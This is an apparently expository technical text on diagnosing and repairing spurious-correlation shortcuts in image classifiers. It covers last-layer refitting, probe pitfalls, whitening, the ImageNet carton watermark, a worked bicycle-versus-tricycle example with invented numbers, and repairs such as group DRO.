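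The same test can show what a special training method has changed. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, reduces the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer after both kinds of training.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
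|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's lead disappeared after the refit, which suggests that it had not produced a better representation. Similarly, across six image and text datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay likewise gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all settings with the original last layer, but the highest with a new one.

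In the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained on artificial data, refitting the last layer sharply reduced the weights on the cue neurons relative to the core neurons, but the cue stayed in the representation. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier could still recognise the background of Waterbirds images with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, so a later change to the last layer could bring the shortcut back.

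Waterbirds, however, is weaker evidence than it appears that networks learn core features despite a spurious correlation. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer to balanced data, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. With ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird species, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. Most of the bird features therefore came from pretraining. On the other image datasets, training on the dataset itself did improve the representation.

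Training a new last layer on top of the network's starting weights is therefore a useful fourth measurement. It shows whether the network learned the core feature from the biased data or already had it. It can also show that training made the representation worse.

### Faults that remain after the refit

In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the last layer explains only part of the problem. They measured how often a ResNet-50 chose the shape when an image's shape and texture pointed to different classes. After ordinary training on ImageNet, it did so 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The new last layer thus achieved about 21% of the gain from training the whole network. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also reduced accuracy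 on normal ImageNet images, to 65.1% and 60.3% respectively. But it suggests that much of the preference for texture is in the representation, at least by this measure.

Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a medical dataset of skin images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They then refitted its last layer on a balanced set with 60 images from each group.

| Group | Old last layer | New last layer |
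|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 65.0% | 98.6% |

A change in class balance could explain much of the worst group's 21-point improvement, so the improvement doesn't by itself show a fault in the last layer. Benign images greatly outnumbered malignant ones in the training set but not in the balanced set. A last layer fitted to equal numbers will classify more lesions as malignant even if it relies on exactly the same features. Among images without a patch, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so the new last layer was barely better at distinguishing benign from malignant lesions.

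The 98.6% is also suspicious because every malignant image with a patch was an edited one, in both the balanced set and the test set. The new last layer may have learned to recognise the inserted patches, which would be a new shortcut. Whenever the original data contain no conflict images, someone has to collect or create them, and the classifier can then use traces of their origin as a cue.

The diagnostic test should therefore report results for all groups, not only the worst. It should also compare the new last layer with one fitted to the same number of images per class, but with the original correlation kept within each class. Only the difference between the two layers' results is due to the cue.

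Le and colleagues also used heatmaps to examine individual neurons. Some responded only to the patch, some only to the lesion, and some to the lesion until a patch appeared, when they switched to the patch. The refit kept some of the neurons that switched. It also set 96% of all weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds, but the method's penalty pushes weights to zero, so a zero weight does not prove that a neuron carried the cue. Le and colleagues caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. They do not settle whether logistic regression failed to select the right neurons or the representation itself was at fault.

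### When training damages the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derived a condition for when ordinary training keeps the core feature. In their model, the label depends on the core feature plus random noise with standard deviation η_core. The cue depends on the label plus noise with standard deviation η_cue. The lowest training loss comes from combining both, with a share

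α = η²_cue / (η²_core + η²_cue)

of the weight on the core feature and the rest on the cue. If the cue is twice as noisy as the core feature, α is 0.8. If the core feature is twice as noisy as the cue, α is 0.2.

A refit may not be enough when the representation mixes the core feature with the cue. Suppose the representation is a single number, α times the core feature plus 1 − α times the cue. Once the cue no longer predicts the label, it is noise. The new last layer can only scale the whole number, so restoring the core feature to full strength means dividing by α, which leaves the cue with a coefficient of (1 − α)/α. That coefficient is 0.25 when α is 0.8 and 4 when α is 0.2. At α = 0.2, the last layer can't strengthen the core feature without adding a great deal of noise. This mixed fault comes entirely from the training data.

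Ye and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. They prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the cue, the error after long training and a refit is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_cue times the best possible, or 1.25 times if the cue is twice as noisy as the core feature. When the core feature is much noisier than the cue, they prove that the error is far above the best possible.

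Real classifiers are not linear, so Ye and colleagues also varied the two kinds of noise on Dominoes with a pretrained network. When the core feature was less noisy than the cue, training on the biased data made a refitted last layer more accurate than one fitted to the original pretrained representation. When the core feature was noisier, training made the refitted layer less accurate. They propose freezing some features learned without labels before ordinary training starts.

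Waterbirds is an example of the favourable case, because the bird always determines the label, while the background mismatches it 5% of the time. Good results on it are therefore limited evidence about other datasets. Wrong labels count as noise in the core feature, so retraining the last layer may not be enough for a pair of classes with many wrong labels and a reliable spurious cue.

When the cue predicts the label perfectly, training does little to make the network learn anything else. How well the network still represents the core feature then depends largely on its starting weights and on how easy that feature is to learn. The network trained on Waterbirds without conflict images already had bird features from ImageNet, while the networks trained on cars and trucks with a perfectly predictive digit started from scratch.

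A refit can also fail to help because nothing was wrong with the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues used chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. Most of the positive images show a drain that doctors had inserted as treatment. Refitting often brought little improvement, and the researchers concluded that the original last layer already weighted the features correctly. Without a reference network, this result would look the same as a fault in the representation.

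### Probes that read a cue

The new last layer in these tests is a linear probe, and a probe can learn a shortcut as the original classifier did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes probing as a correlational method with a considerable risk of finding spurious correlations, because representations have so many dimensions. Balancing the data removes the known cue but not unnoticed ones.

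Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how well a probe can do without ever seeing the thing it is supposed to detect. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings. For each object, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit a probe to 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
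3. Fit a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average. The probes fitted to false positives were right 74% of the time, even though none of their training images contained the object. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The two kinds of probe also relied on similar directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms.

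Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. They count any feature as spurious if it predicts the object without being necessary for it, such as the stable behind a horse. But the false positives for "horse" could also include cows, whose legs and fur resemble a horse's. A probe fitted to cows would find horses by properties of the animal rather than the background. The experiment therefore shows that we cannot infer what a probe has learned from its accuracy, but it does not show how much of that accuracy comes from context.

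A perfect fit on so few examples is not informative either. All 148 objects were perfectly separable in the training data because the representation had far more dimensions than there were images. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends probes based on counterfactual data, such as pictures in which a cat replaces a dog. The output of a probe for a core feature should change when someone edits that feature, but not when someone edits the surroundings.

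A probe can decode a feature that later layers never use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a short proof. Two kinds of input must be linearly separable at some layer to affect the network's output differently, but a later layer can still map both to the same value. The diagnostic test looks for features that are present but unused. A good probe and a bad classifier together indicate a fault after the layer where the probe was fitted. If that is the layer just before the scores, the fault can only be in the last layer.

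### Whitening the representation

A probe can also fail to find a core feature that is present. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this is likely when a cue varies more strongly than the core feature. With little or no penalty, logistic regression on separable data tends towards the smallest weights that keep the margin, as in Puli and colleagues' example. Let λₖ be the variance of the representation along its k-th principal direction, and let vₖ be how much the classifier relies on that direction after correcting for its scale. The quantity that the solution minimises is then

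Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

To change the probe's output by the same typical amount, a direction with a variance of 25 needs a weight one-fifth as large as a direction with a variance of 1, so its squared-weight penalty is one twenty-fifth as large. If a cue lies along the high-variance direction and the core feature along the low-variance one, the probe will favour the cue even if it is less reliable. A stronger penalty on the weights also pushes the probe towards the cue. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* supports this account, reporting that the main principal components of image representations usually contain spurious features.

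Whitening removes the preference by shifting and rescaling the representation so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. It requires no knowledge of the cue. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial examples like those of Puli and colleagues. The cue again matched the label 90% of the time, but it had five times the scale of the core feature, and they varied the number of noise dimensions. When there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, accuracy after whitening was nearly perfect, even in the worst group. Accuracy declined with more noise dimensions but stayed well above that of a classifier without whitening.

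Their theorem gives the weights that the classifier approaches in large datasets with more noise dimensions than examples. With the values from the experiment, the core feature gets a weight of about 0.97 and the cue about 0.004. The cue is five times as large as the core feature, so it contributes about 0.02 to the score, roughly 1/46 of the core feature's contribution.

They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks, including when whitening is added to deep feature reweighting. However, whitening also enlarges directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise. This weakness matters for small balanced sets. Holstege and colleagues use a statistical correction for it, because simple variance estimates become unreliable when there are about as many dimensions as images, or more.

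In the invented case of 60, 64 and 93%, whitening the representation and refitting the last layer is therefore a sensible check before concluding that the representation is at fault. If the result rises from 64% to 88%, the representation already contained the core feature, in low-variance directions that the first probe had barely used. Whitening cannot restore a missing feature, and it does not prevent the refitted layer from relying on a cue that predicts the label better than the core feature does in the refit data.

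## Two errors diagnosed: envelope called carton, bicycle called tricycle

Researchers have measured a strong cue for cartons in dozens of networks, but they haven't measured its effect on envelopes in particular. Nobody appears to have published a study of bicycles mistaken for tricycles, so we have to diagnose that error with tests that worked on other classes.

### The watermark on the cartons

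Many training images in ImageNet's carton class (cardboard boxes) have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. Sellers probably added the text to pictures of their goods before posting them.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, checked 100 of the training images by hand and found the watermark in 42, so the true share is probably between 32% and 52%. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports watermarks of any kind in 90 of the 1,300 training images of Granny Smith apples. That is only 7%, but it seemed higher than in other classes, and a classifier had learned to associate text with these apples.

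None of the 50 cartons in the validation set has the Chinese watermark. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested recognised 24 of them (48%), compared with an accuracy of 76% over all classes. The missing watermark could explain this gap, but some classes are harder than others. A heatmap isn't enough to tell whether the model relies on the watermark, because the watermark lies on top of the carton. Li and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why nobody had noticed the shortcut, although Chormai and colleagues credit earlier work with finding it in VGG16 by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy.

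To test the cue directly, Li and colleagues wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white, across the centre of each of the 50,000 validation images. They called the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88% (from 24 to 44 of the 50 images). The cartons it now labelled correctly included some it had previously called a cradle, a printer and a modem.

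The network had become more likely to predict "carton" whatever the picture showed, including a goldfish, so this gain does not mean that it had become better at recognising cartons. The average probability of "carton" over all images rose from 0.07% to 7.6%.

Many of the errors behind the lost accuracy probably went to classes other than "carton". The network lost about 13,350 correct answers, while an average "carton" probability of 7.6% is equivalent to about 3,800 fully confident "carton" answers. The actual number of "carton" answers could be higher, because the network may have given many of them with less than full confidence.

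Other networks reacted in the same direction but usually less strongly. The table converts the gains on cartons into images.

| Network | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark | Extra cartons recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | 20 |
| RegNet, a large convolutional network | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 points | 16 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 points | 17 |
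| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 points | 17 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | WIT, captioned web images | 76.5% | −4.4 points | 6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million images | 72.7% | −4.9 points | 6 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 77.9% | −3.6 points | 8 |

Li and colleagues report that the models in their main comparison lose an average of 10.7 points over all classes but gain an average of 26.7 points, or about 13 images, on cartons. (The ResNet-50's loss is also 26.7 points, by coincidence.) The models all date from 2022 or earlier.

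The CLIP versions in the table were not trained on ImageNet labels. Li and colleagues conclude that these models still rely on the watermark, and point out that cartons in LAION carry watermarks too. The evidence for this is weaker than for the ResNet-50. With only 50 cartons, a gain of 6 correct images has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 21 percentage points, even if the watermark made no correct answer wrong. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set with ten cartons, the two smaller CLIP versions got no more cartons right with the watermark, while the ResNet-50 got seven more right.

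The watermark also raised CLIP's average probability of "carton" across all images by only 0.01 to 0.03 points. So the shortcut may help CLIP name an actual carton but would rarely make it call another object a carton.

### Comparing the watermark with other text

As a control, Li and colleagues repeated the test on the ResNet-50 with different text.

| Text over the image | Change in accuracy, all classes | Extra cartons recognised, out of 50 |
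|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 points | 20 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 points | 17 |
| Chinese numerals, one to six | −6.1 points | 11 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 points | 9 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 points | 4 |
| Latin letters, a to l | −5.5 points | 2 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 points | 2 |

With the English word as the control, the Chinese text accounts for 16 of the 20 extra "carton" answers, or 32 points. The Arabic text lowered overall accuracy more than the Chinese numerals did, but it produced only 2 extra "carton" answers, compared with 11 for the numerals. The "carton" answers are therefore not just a side effect of damaging the picture.

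The control is less convincing for the loss over all classes. Complex Chinese characters look more like the original watermark than Latin letters do, but they also have more strokes and so cover more of the picture. Some of the difference between −26.6 and −6.4 points may come from this extra coverage.

### What the watermark does to an envelope

ImageNet-W includes the 50 validation envelopes, but Li and colleagues give no separate result for them. The closest evidence comes from Chormai and colleagues, who looked for classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons. They chose the four classes for which "carton" was among the network's top three predictions on at least 10% of the validation images: crate, envelope, packet and safe.

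They then had the network choose among these four classes and carton. They copied watermarks from three carton training images and added one to each of a random quarter of the non-carton pictures. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. With 50 pictures per class, 50 of the 250 pictures had a watermark, and the network lost about 15 correct answers. The watermarks therefore caused a net loss of roughly three correct answers for every ten watermarked pictures. This is an average over four classes, and the loss for envelopes alone could be higher or lower.

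The ResNet-50's average probability of "carton" on watermarked images was much lower, at 7.6%. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different networks and tasks, one with five possible answers and the other with 1,000. But we should still expect some difference, because a picture that already looks a little like a carton, such as one of an envelope, needs less additional evidence to be called a carton than a picture of a goldfish does.

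A rough calculation shows how strongly a watermark favors "carton" over "envelope". The watermark study in the next subsection began with 1,000 ImageNet images, two of which already had Chinese watermarks. If envelopes have them at the same 0.2% rate, watermarks are 210 times as common on cartons, where the rate is 42%. A predictor that weighed this evidence correctly (ln 210, or about 5.3 in log-odds) would call a watermarked envelope a carton unless the rest of the picture made "envelope" more than 210 times as likely as "carton". Because the 0.2% estimate is based on only two images, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 60 to more than 1,500. Even a ratio of 60 would be enough to outweigh a fairly clear view of an envelope.

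### Where the carton fault lies

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether 20 networks trained on ImageNet respond to the watermark. They took the 998 sampled images without Chinese watermarks and made a copy of each with seven random characters in a random place. For every unit of the representation, they measured how well its value alone separated the copies from the originals. They used the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, because a unit can respond to a watermark by becoming less active.

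Many of the units were sensitive to Chinese characters. Several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, had units that scored above 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation. These representations clearly contain information about the watermark.

Bykov and colleagues also applied the test to the class scores. Nearly all the networks had scores that were sensitive to Chinese characters, and in GoogLeNet 285 of the 1,000 classes were. The classes most sensitive to Latin letters were ones where text is natural, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Those sensitive to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. This may explain which classes the ResNet-50 wrongly chose in some of its other errors on ImageNet-W. Calling a watermarked envelope a "safe" may therefore have the same cause as calling one a carton.

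A different last layer might still be able to ignore the watermark. To test this, Li and colleagues froze the ResNet-50's representation and trained the last layer further on ordinary ImageNet images and copies overlaid with random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The characters varied in number, size and position. As a control, they trained the last layer further on ordinary images alone.

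| Last layer | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark | Extra cartons recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | −26.6 points | 20 |
| Retrained on ordinary images | 76.4% | −25.4 points | 15 |
| Retrained with watermarked copies | 76.3% | −5.8 points | 7 |

The gain on cartons fell from 30 to 14 points, or from 15 images to 7. This figure is imprecise, because retraining on ordinary images had already changed it by 5 images. The result over all classes is more reliable because it is based on 50,000 images. With the watermark present, accuracy was 51.0% after ordinary retraining and 70.5% after retraining with watermarked copies. The representation was the same in both cases, so it must already have contained the information needed to classify the additional images correctly. Changing the last layer recovered 77% of the accuracy lost to the watermark.

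Most of the fault is therefore in the last layer, at least in this ResNet-50. The remaining loss of 5.8 points is no larger than the loss from writing an English word across the image, so much of it may come from covering part of the object. We would need to train a network from the start with watermarked copies to find out whether the representation also contributes.

Chormai and colleagues obtained a similar result with VGG16 on their five classes. A last layer retrained on watermarked pictures was 4.8 points more accurate than the original, which is most of the 6 points lost to the watermark. The new layer only had to distinguish five classes, though, which may account for some of the gain.

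Bykov and colleagues provide evidence that a classifier can recognise objects without the units that respond most to the watermark. They fitted a new last layer to DenseNet-161's frozen representation, using Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs. Some of the new class scores were also sensitive to the watermark. Leaving out the 0.5% of units that responded most to it made the scores much less sensitive, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

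For a single watermarked envelope, the diagnosis can go as follows:

1. Erase the watermark, and in a second copy erase an equally large strip elsewhere on the envelope. If only the first edit changes the answer to "envelope", the watermark caused the error.
2. Sort the units by how much each adds to the lead of "carton" over "envelope".
3. Run the highest-ranked units on other pictures with and without a watermark. Units that respond in all of them are detecting the watermark rather than something about this envelope.
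4. Retrain the last layer with watermarks on all classes, and check the unedited photograph again.

If the classifier still predicts "carton" after the last step, its representation may mix the watermark with the object, or the envelope may also look like a carton.

### Envelopes without a watermark

Most photographs of envelopes have no watermark, so the watermark shortcut cannot explain why a classifier calls one of them a carton. By the estimates above, 58% of carton images and 99.8% of other images have no watermark, so the absence of one makes "carton" slightly less likely. The shortcut would instead make a classifier miss cartons in photographs without a watermark.

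No study seems to have reported how often a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes calls an envelope a carton. The criterion of Chormai and colleagues implies that "carton" was among VGG16's top three answers for at least 5 of the 50 envelopes, but it is not an error for "carton" to rank second or third. They also plot the network's confusions among their five classes, but the error rate with five possible answers may differ from the rate with 1,000.

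Their results do show that errors among these classes are common without the watermark. Accuracy on the 250 unmarked pictures was 82%, which means about 45 errors. Three other explanations are worth checking.

The label may be doubtful. A padded mailer could pass for a packet, and a stiff cardboard mailer could be called an envelope or a flat box. We can check by asking several people to name the object without showing them the label or the classifier's answer. If they disagree, we can't learn much about the classifier from the photograph.

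The picture may also contain a carton, for example under a stack of letters. Cropping the photograph to each object in turn shows which one led the classifier to answer "carton". If it was the carton, the classifier correctly named an object in the picture and did not rely on a spurious cue.

The envelope may also look like a carton, since both can be brown and rectangular, with folded flaps, tape and an address label. These properties belong to the envelope itself, so they are not cues. To test whether colour causes the error, we can turn the brown paper white and, as a control, a different shade of brown. If only white paper removes the error, the classifier depends too much on colour. We can then refit the last layer on equal numbers of brown envelopes, white envelopes, brown cartons and white cartons. If the classifier improves, the last layer was probably at fault. If it doesn't, but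 a network trained on such a balanced set does well, the original representation probably lacks a usable feature that distinguishes envelopes from cartons, such as thickness.

An invented example shows why these explanations have to be kept separate. Suppose a classifier calls 4 of 50 unmarked envelopes cartons. It calls 5 of them cartons when an English word is added across the pictures as a control, and 19 when a Chinese watermark is added instead. The watermark has a large effect, causing 14 more errors than the control. But it doesn't explain any of the 4 original errors, because those photographs had no watermark. Retraining the last layer with watermarks might fix none of them.

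### Bicycles that have no class of their own

To diagnose why a classifier calls a bicycle a tricycle, we first need to know which classes it can choose from. ImageNet has a tricycle class, but its only bicycle classes are for mountain bikes and tandems. A classifier trained on it may call a racing bike or a child's bicycle a tricycle because the right class is missing.

The automatic check by Peychev and colleagues can recognise such a case, but it does not show why the classifier chose "tricycle" over "mountain bike", which is usually the closer match. The classifier may have relied on a cue in the image. To separate this cause from the missing bicycle class, we can fit a new last layer that includes the class. Errors that disappear were due to the missing class, and those that remain need another explanation.

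ImageNet's tricycle class may also contain some wrong labels. Its full name is "tricycle, trike, velocipede", and "velocipede" can also mean an early bicycle with pedals on the front wheel. ImageNet's images came from web searches for the class names, so some two-wheeled velocipedes may have been labeled as tricycles. This is a conjecture, but it can easily be checked by looking through the training images. It matters most if the misclassified bicycle is an old one.

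### Rival explanations for the tricycle

Suppose now that the classifier has separate classes for bicycles and tricycles, and that someone has confirmed the label. There are several possible explanations.

If most tricycles in the training set have small children on them, the classifier may treat a child as a cue for "tricycle". Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature harmful when it alone can make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. A simple test is to show the classifier children with no vehicle. As with the hummingbird feeders, though, a picture gives stronger evidence when its correct label is one the classifier can choose, so a child on a bicycle is a better test.

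The clearest sign of a background cue is the direction of the errors. Lynch and colleagues found that their networks tended to mistake a dog for the breed that usually appeared against the same background in training. For example, the networks most often mistook dachshunds in the snow for Labradors, and most Labradors in the training set were in the snow. Each breed had the same number of images, so a preference for common classes could not explain this. If pavements are a cue for tricycles, the classifier should mistake bicycles on pavements for tricycles rather than for some other vehicle.

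Such an error could also come from a missing cue. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a forest is a cue for "mountain bike", so a photo of a mountain bike in town lacks a cue that normally raises the score for that class. Placing the bike on a plain grey background can separate the two explanations. If the classifier predicts "tricycle" as often on grey as on pavement, the missing forest is the more likely cause.

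A bicycle's wheels overlap when seen from the front, and a bag or a leg can cover one of them. The classifier then has too little evidence about the object and may rely on the rider or the surroundings instead.

From some angles, exactly three wheels are visible on a child's bicycle with training wheels. Vasudevan and colleagues would probably count it as an unusual example, a category that includes borderline members of a class, such as the puppies of a dog breed. The classifier may be using the right feature, the number of wheels, on a difficult case.

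The network may not register the number of wheels because the third wheel is too small a detail for it to have learned. *BIKED* (2021), a dataset of bicycle designs, offers a parallel. Track bikes differ from other types mainly in having a single gear, which is hard to see in a picture. A network that worked from images had more trouble with them than two other classifiers did, one of which used design parameters instead of images. All three also struggled with overlapping classes and class imbalance, so the comparison only suggests that small decisive parts are a problem.

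The tests and predicted results are as follows.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Child rider | Replace the child with an adult, or with another child as a control | "Tricycle" becomes rarer only with the adult |
| Pavement | Show the same bicycle on a pavement, on a forest trail and on plain grey | "Tricycle" is common only on the pavement |
| Missing forest | Same three backgrounds | "Tricycle" is equally common on pavement and grey, and rarer on the trail |
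| Hidden wheel | Cover one wheel in side views, or an equal area elsewhere as a control | Errors increase only when a wheel is covered, whoever the rider is |
| Training wheels | Edit them out, or edit out a basket as a control | "Tricycle" becomes rarer only without the training wheels |
| Number of wheels not represented | Refit the last layer on photographs balanced for rider, background and angle | Little improvement, although a network trained on balanced data does well |

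The spuriosity rankings of Wang and colleagues can be used to test some of these explanations without editing images. If a child is a cue for tricycles, accuracy on tricycles should be highest where a child is prominent, and accuracy on bicycles should be lowest there. But natural photographs seldom differ in only one respect. Small children often ride bicycles with training wheels on pavements, so children, training wheels and pavements could all be common among the errors even if only one of them causes the errors.

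The explanations can also be true together. If a network does not encode the number of wheels, it must distinguish the classes by other features, and the rider may be the best remaining evidence. Replacing the child would then change the prediction, but the fault would still be in the representation.

### A worked diagnosis of the tricycle error

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier with bicycle and tricycle classes receives 200 photographs labelled "bicycle" and calls 40 of them tricycles. Two people check the 40 and find 5 that really show a tricycle and 3 that show a bicycle with a tricycle elsewhere in the picture. That leaves 32 errors to explain.

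A child is riding in 22 of the 32 misclassified pictures (69%), but in only 30 of the 160 correctly classified ones (19%). A pavement is visible in 24 of the misclassified pictures (75%) and in 88 of the correctly classified ones (55%). Either feature could be causing the errors. To separate their effects, an editor takes 100 other photographs of bicycles and makes four versions of each, replacing the rider and the background every time. The table gives the number of bicycles called tricycles.

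| | On a lawn | On a pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult rider | 4 | 7 |
| Child rider | 22 | 31 |

Showing a child instead of an adult adds 18 errors on the lawn and 24 on the pavement, an average of 21 percentage points. Showing pavement instead of lawn adds 3 errors with an adult and 9 with a child, an average of 6 points. All four versions have the same kinds of edit, so damage from the editing should affect them about equally.

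Suppose that on the pavement, the classifier calls 26 bicycles tricycles only with the child and 2 only with the adult. The 95% confidence interval for the child's effect is then about 15 to 33 percentage points. Suppose also that with an adult rider, it calls 5 bicycles tricycles only on the pavement and 2 only off it. The interval for the pavement's effect is then −2 to 8 points, so the pavement may have no effect of its own.

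If a child is a cue for "tricycle", an adult should be a cue for "bicycle". The classifier recognises 57 of 60 tricycles with children on them (95%), but only 39 of 60 with adults (65%), which supports the explanation. A child on a full-sized bicycle looks out of proportion, so some doubt remains. The experiment is worth repeating with children's bicycles, with and without riders.

To find out which part of the network causes the error, the researchers next refit the last layer on equal numbers of photographs of bicycles with children, bicycles with adults, tricycles with children and tricycles with adults. They then test it on new photographs of children on bicycles.

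Accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, compared with 91% for a network trained on balanced data. The fault is therefore mostly in the last layer, which gave too much weight to the rider. A rise to only 73% would have suggested that the fault was in the representation.

Even so, the new last layer may not rely on the number of wheels. To check, the editor removes the third wheel from 50 pictures of tricycles. If the classifier still labels 45 of them "tricycle", it probably recognises tricycles by some other part, such as a low frame or pedals on the front wheel. That would work for most children's tricycles but could fail on an adult cargo tricycle.

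Finally, the researchers return to the 32 errors, because an effect found in other photographs may not explain every one of them. In the 22 pictures that show a child, replacing the child with an adult corrects 15 errors, while replacing the child with another child corrects only 2. Of the remaining 17 errors, removing training wheels corrects 5, and photographing the same bicycle from the side corrects 4. The other 8 are unexplained. The child rider is the main cause, but correcting for this cue alone would leave about half of the errors.

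The table compares the signs to look for in the two diagnoses.

| Sign | Envelope called carton | Bicycle called tricycle | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have not seen the label disagree with it | The object is a flat cardboard box | The object has three wheels | Wrong or doubtful label |
| The right name is not on the list | Not in ImageNet, which has both classes | In ImageNet, every bicycle except mountain bikes and tandems | Missing class |
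| Adding a cue produces the error, and the control does not | Chinese watermark, with English text as the control | Child rider, with another adult as the control | Shortcut |
| The error occurs without the cue | Unmarked brown envelope, correct when recoloured white | Adult rider and a hidden wheel, correct in a side view | Similar appearance or too little evidence |
| A new last layer corrects most of the errors | Measured for the watermark: 77% of the loss over all classes in a ResNet-50 | Not measured | Last layer |
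| A new last layer does not help, but training on balanced data does | Not measured for unmarked envelopes | Not measured, but expected if the network does not register the number of wheels | Representation |

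## Repairing the classifier and checking the repair

The right repair depends on the cause of the error. If the last layer gives a cue too much weight, refitting that layer on images in which the cue no longer predicts the label is often enough. If the representation lacks the core feature, refitting the last layer can't add it, so the network needs retraining, usually with new images. Wrong labels need correcting, and a classifier with no bicycle class needs one.

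The choice of method also depends on what is known about the cue. Some methods need a label for the cue in every training image, such as "water" or "land" for each bird photograph. Others need only the kind of cue, and a third set of methods tries to infer which group each image belongs to.

### Repairs that need a cue label for every image

The simplest repair is to balance the groups, either by sampling or by discarding images. Balanced sampling draws from every group equally often, so on Waterbirds each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Subsampling keeps 56 images from every group, which avoids the repetition but leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images. Either way, the background no longer predicts the label. Balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, and lowered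 average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) weights the groups by their losses instead of their sizes. It looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight q_g.
2. Draw an image from a random group g and compute its loss.
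3. Multiply q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the network along the image's gradient, multiplied by q_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If η is 0.01 and the loss stays at 2 in one group and 0.1 in another, the first group has 6.7 times the weight of the second after 100 draws from each. As the first group's loss falls, its weight grows more slowly.

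Group DRO fails if the network can memorise the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. With the usual weight decay, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues raised this to 84.6% by making the weight decay 10,000 times stronger. Ordinary training with the same strong weight decay got 21.3%, so the improvement came from combining it with group DRO. Because small groups have larger gaps between training and test accuracy, they also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best result of a wider search was 91.4% in the worst group and 93.5% on average.

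Last-layer retraining needs cue labels only for the held-out images used in the refit. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to reach 92.9% on Waterbirds, matching methods that retrain the whole network. It is therefore a sensible first repair when the diagnosis points to the last layer.

### Repairs that need only the kind of cue

Nobody has labelled the backgrounds or watermarks in all of ImageNet. But someone who knows that watermarks are a problem can write a program that adds them to any image. Augmentation uses such a program during training:

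1. Choose a change that alters the cue and leaves the object alone.
2. Apply it to a random share of the images, with the same share in every class.
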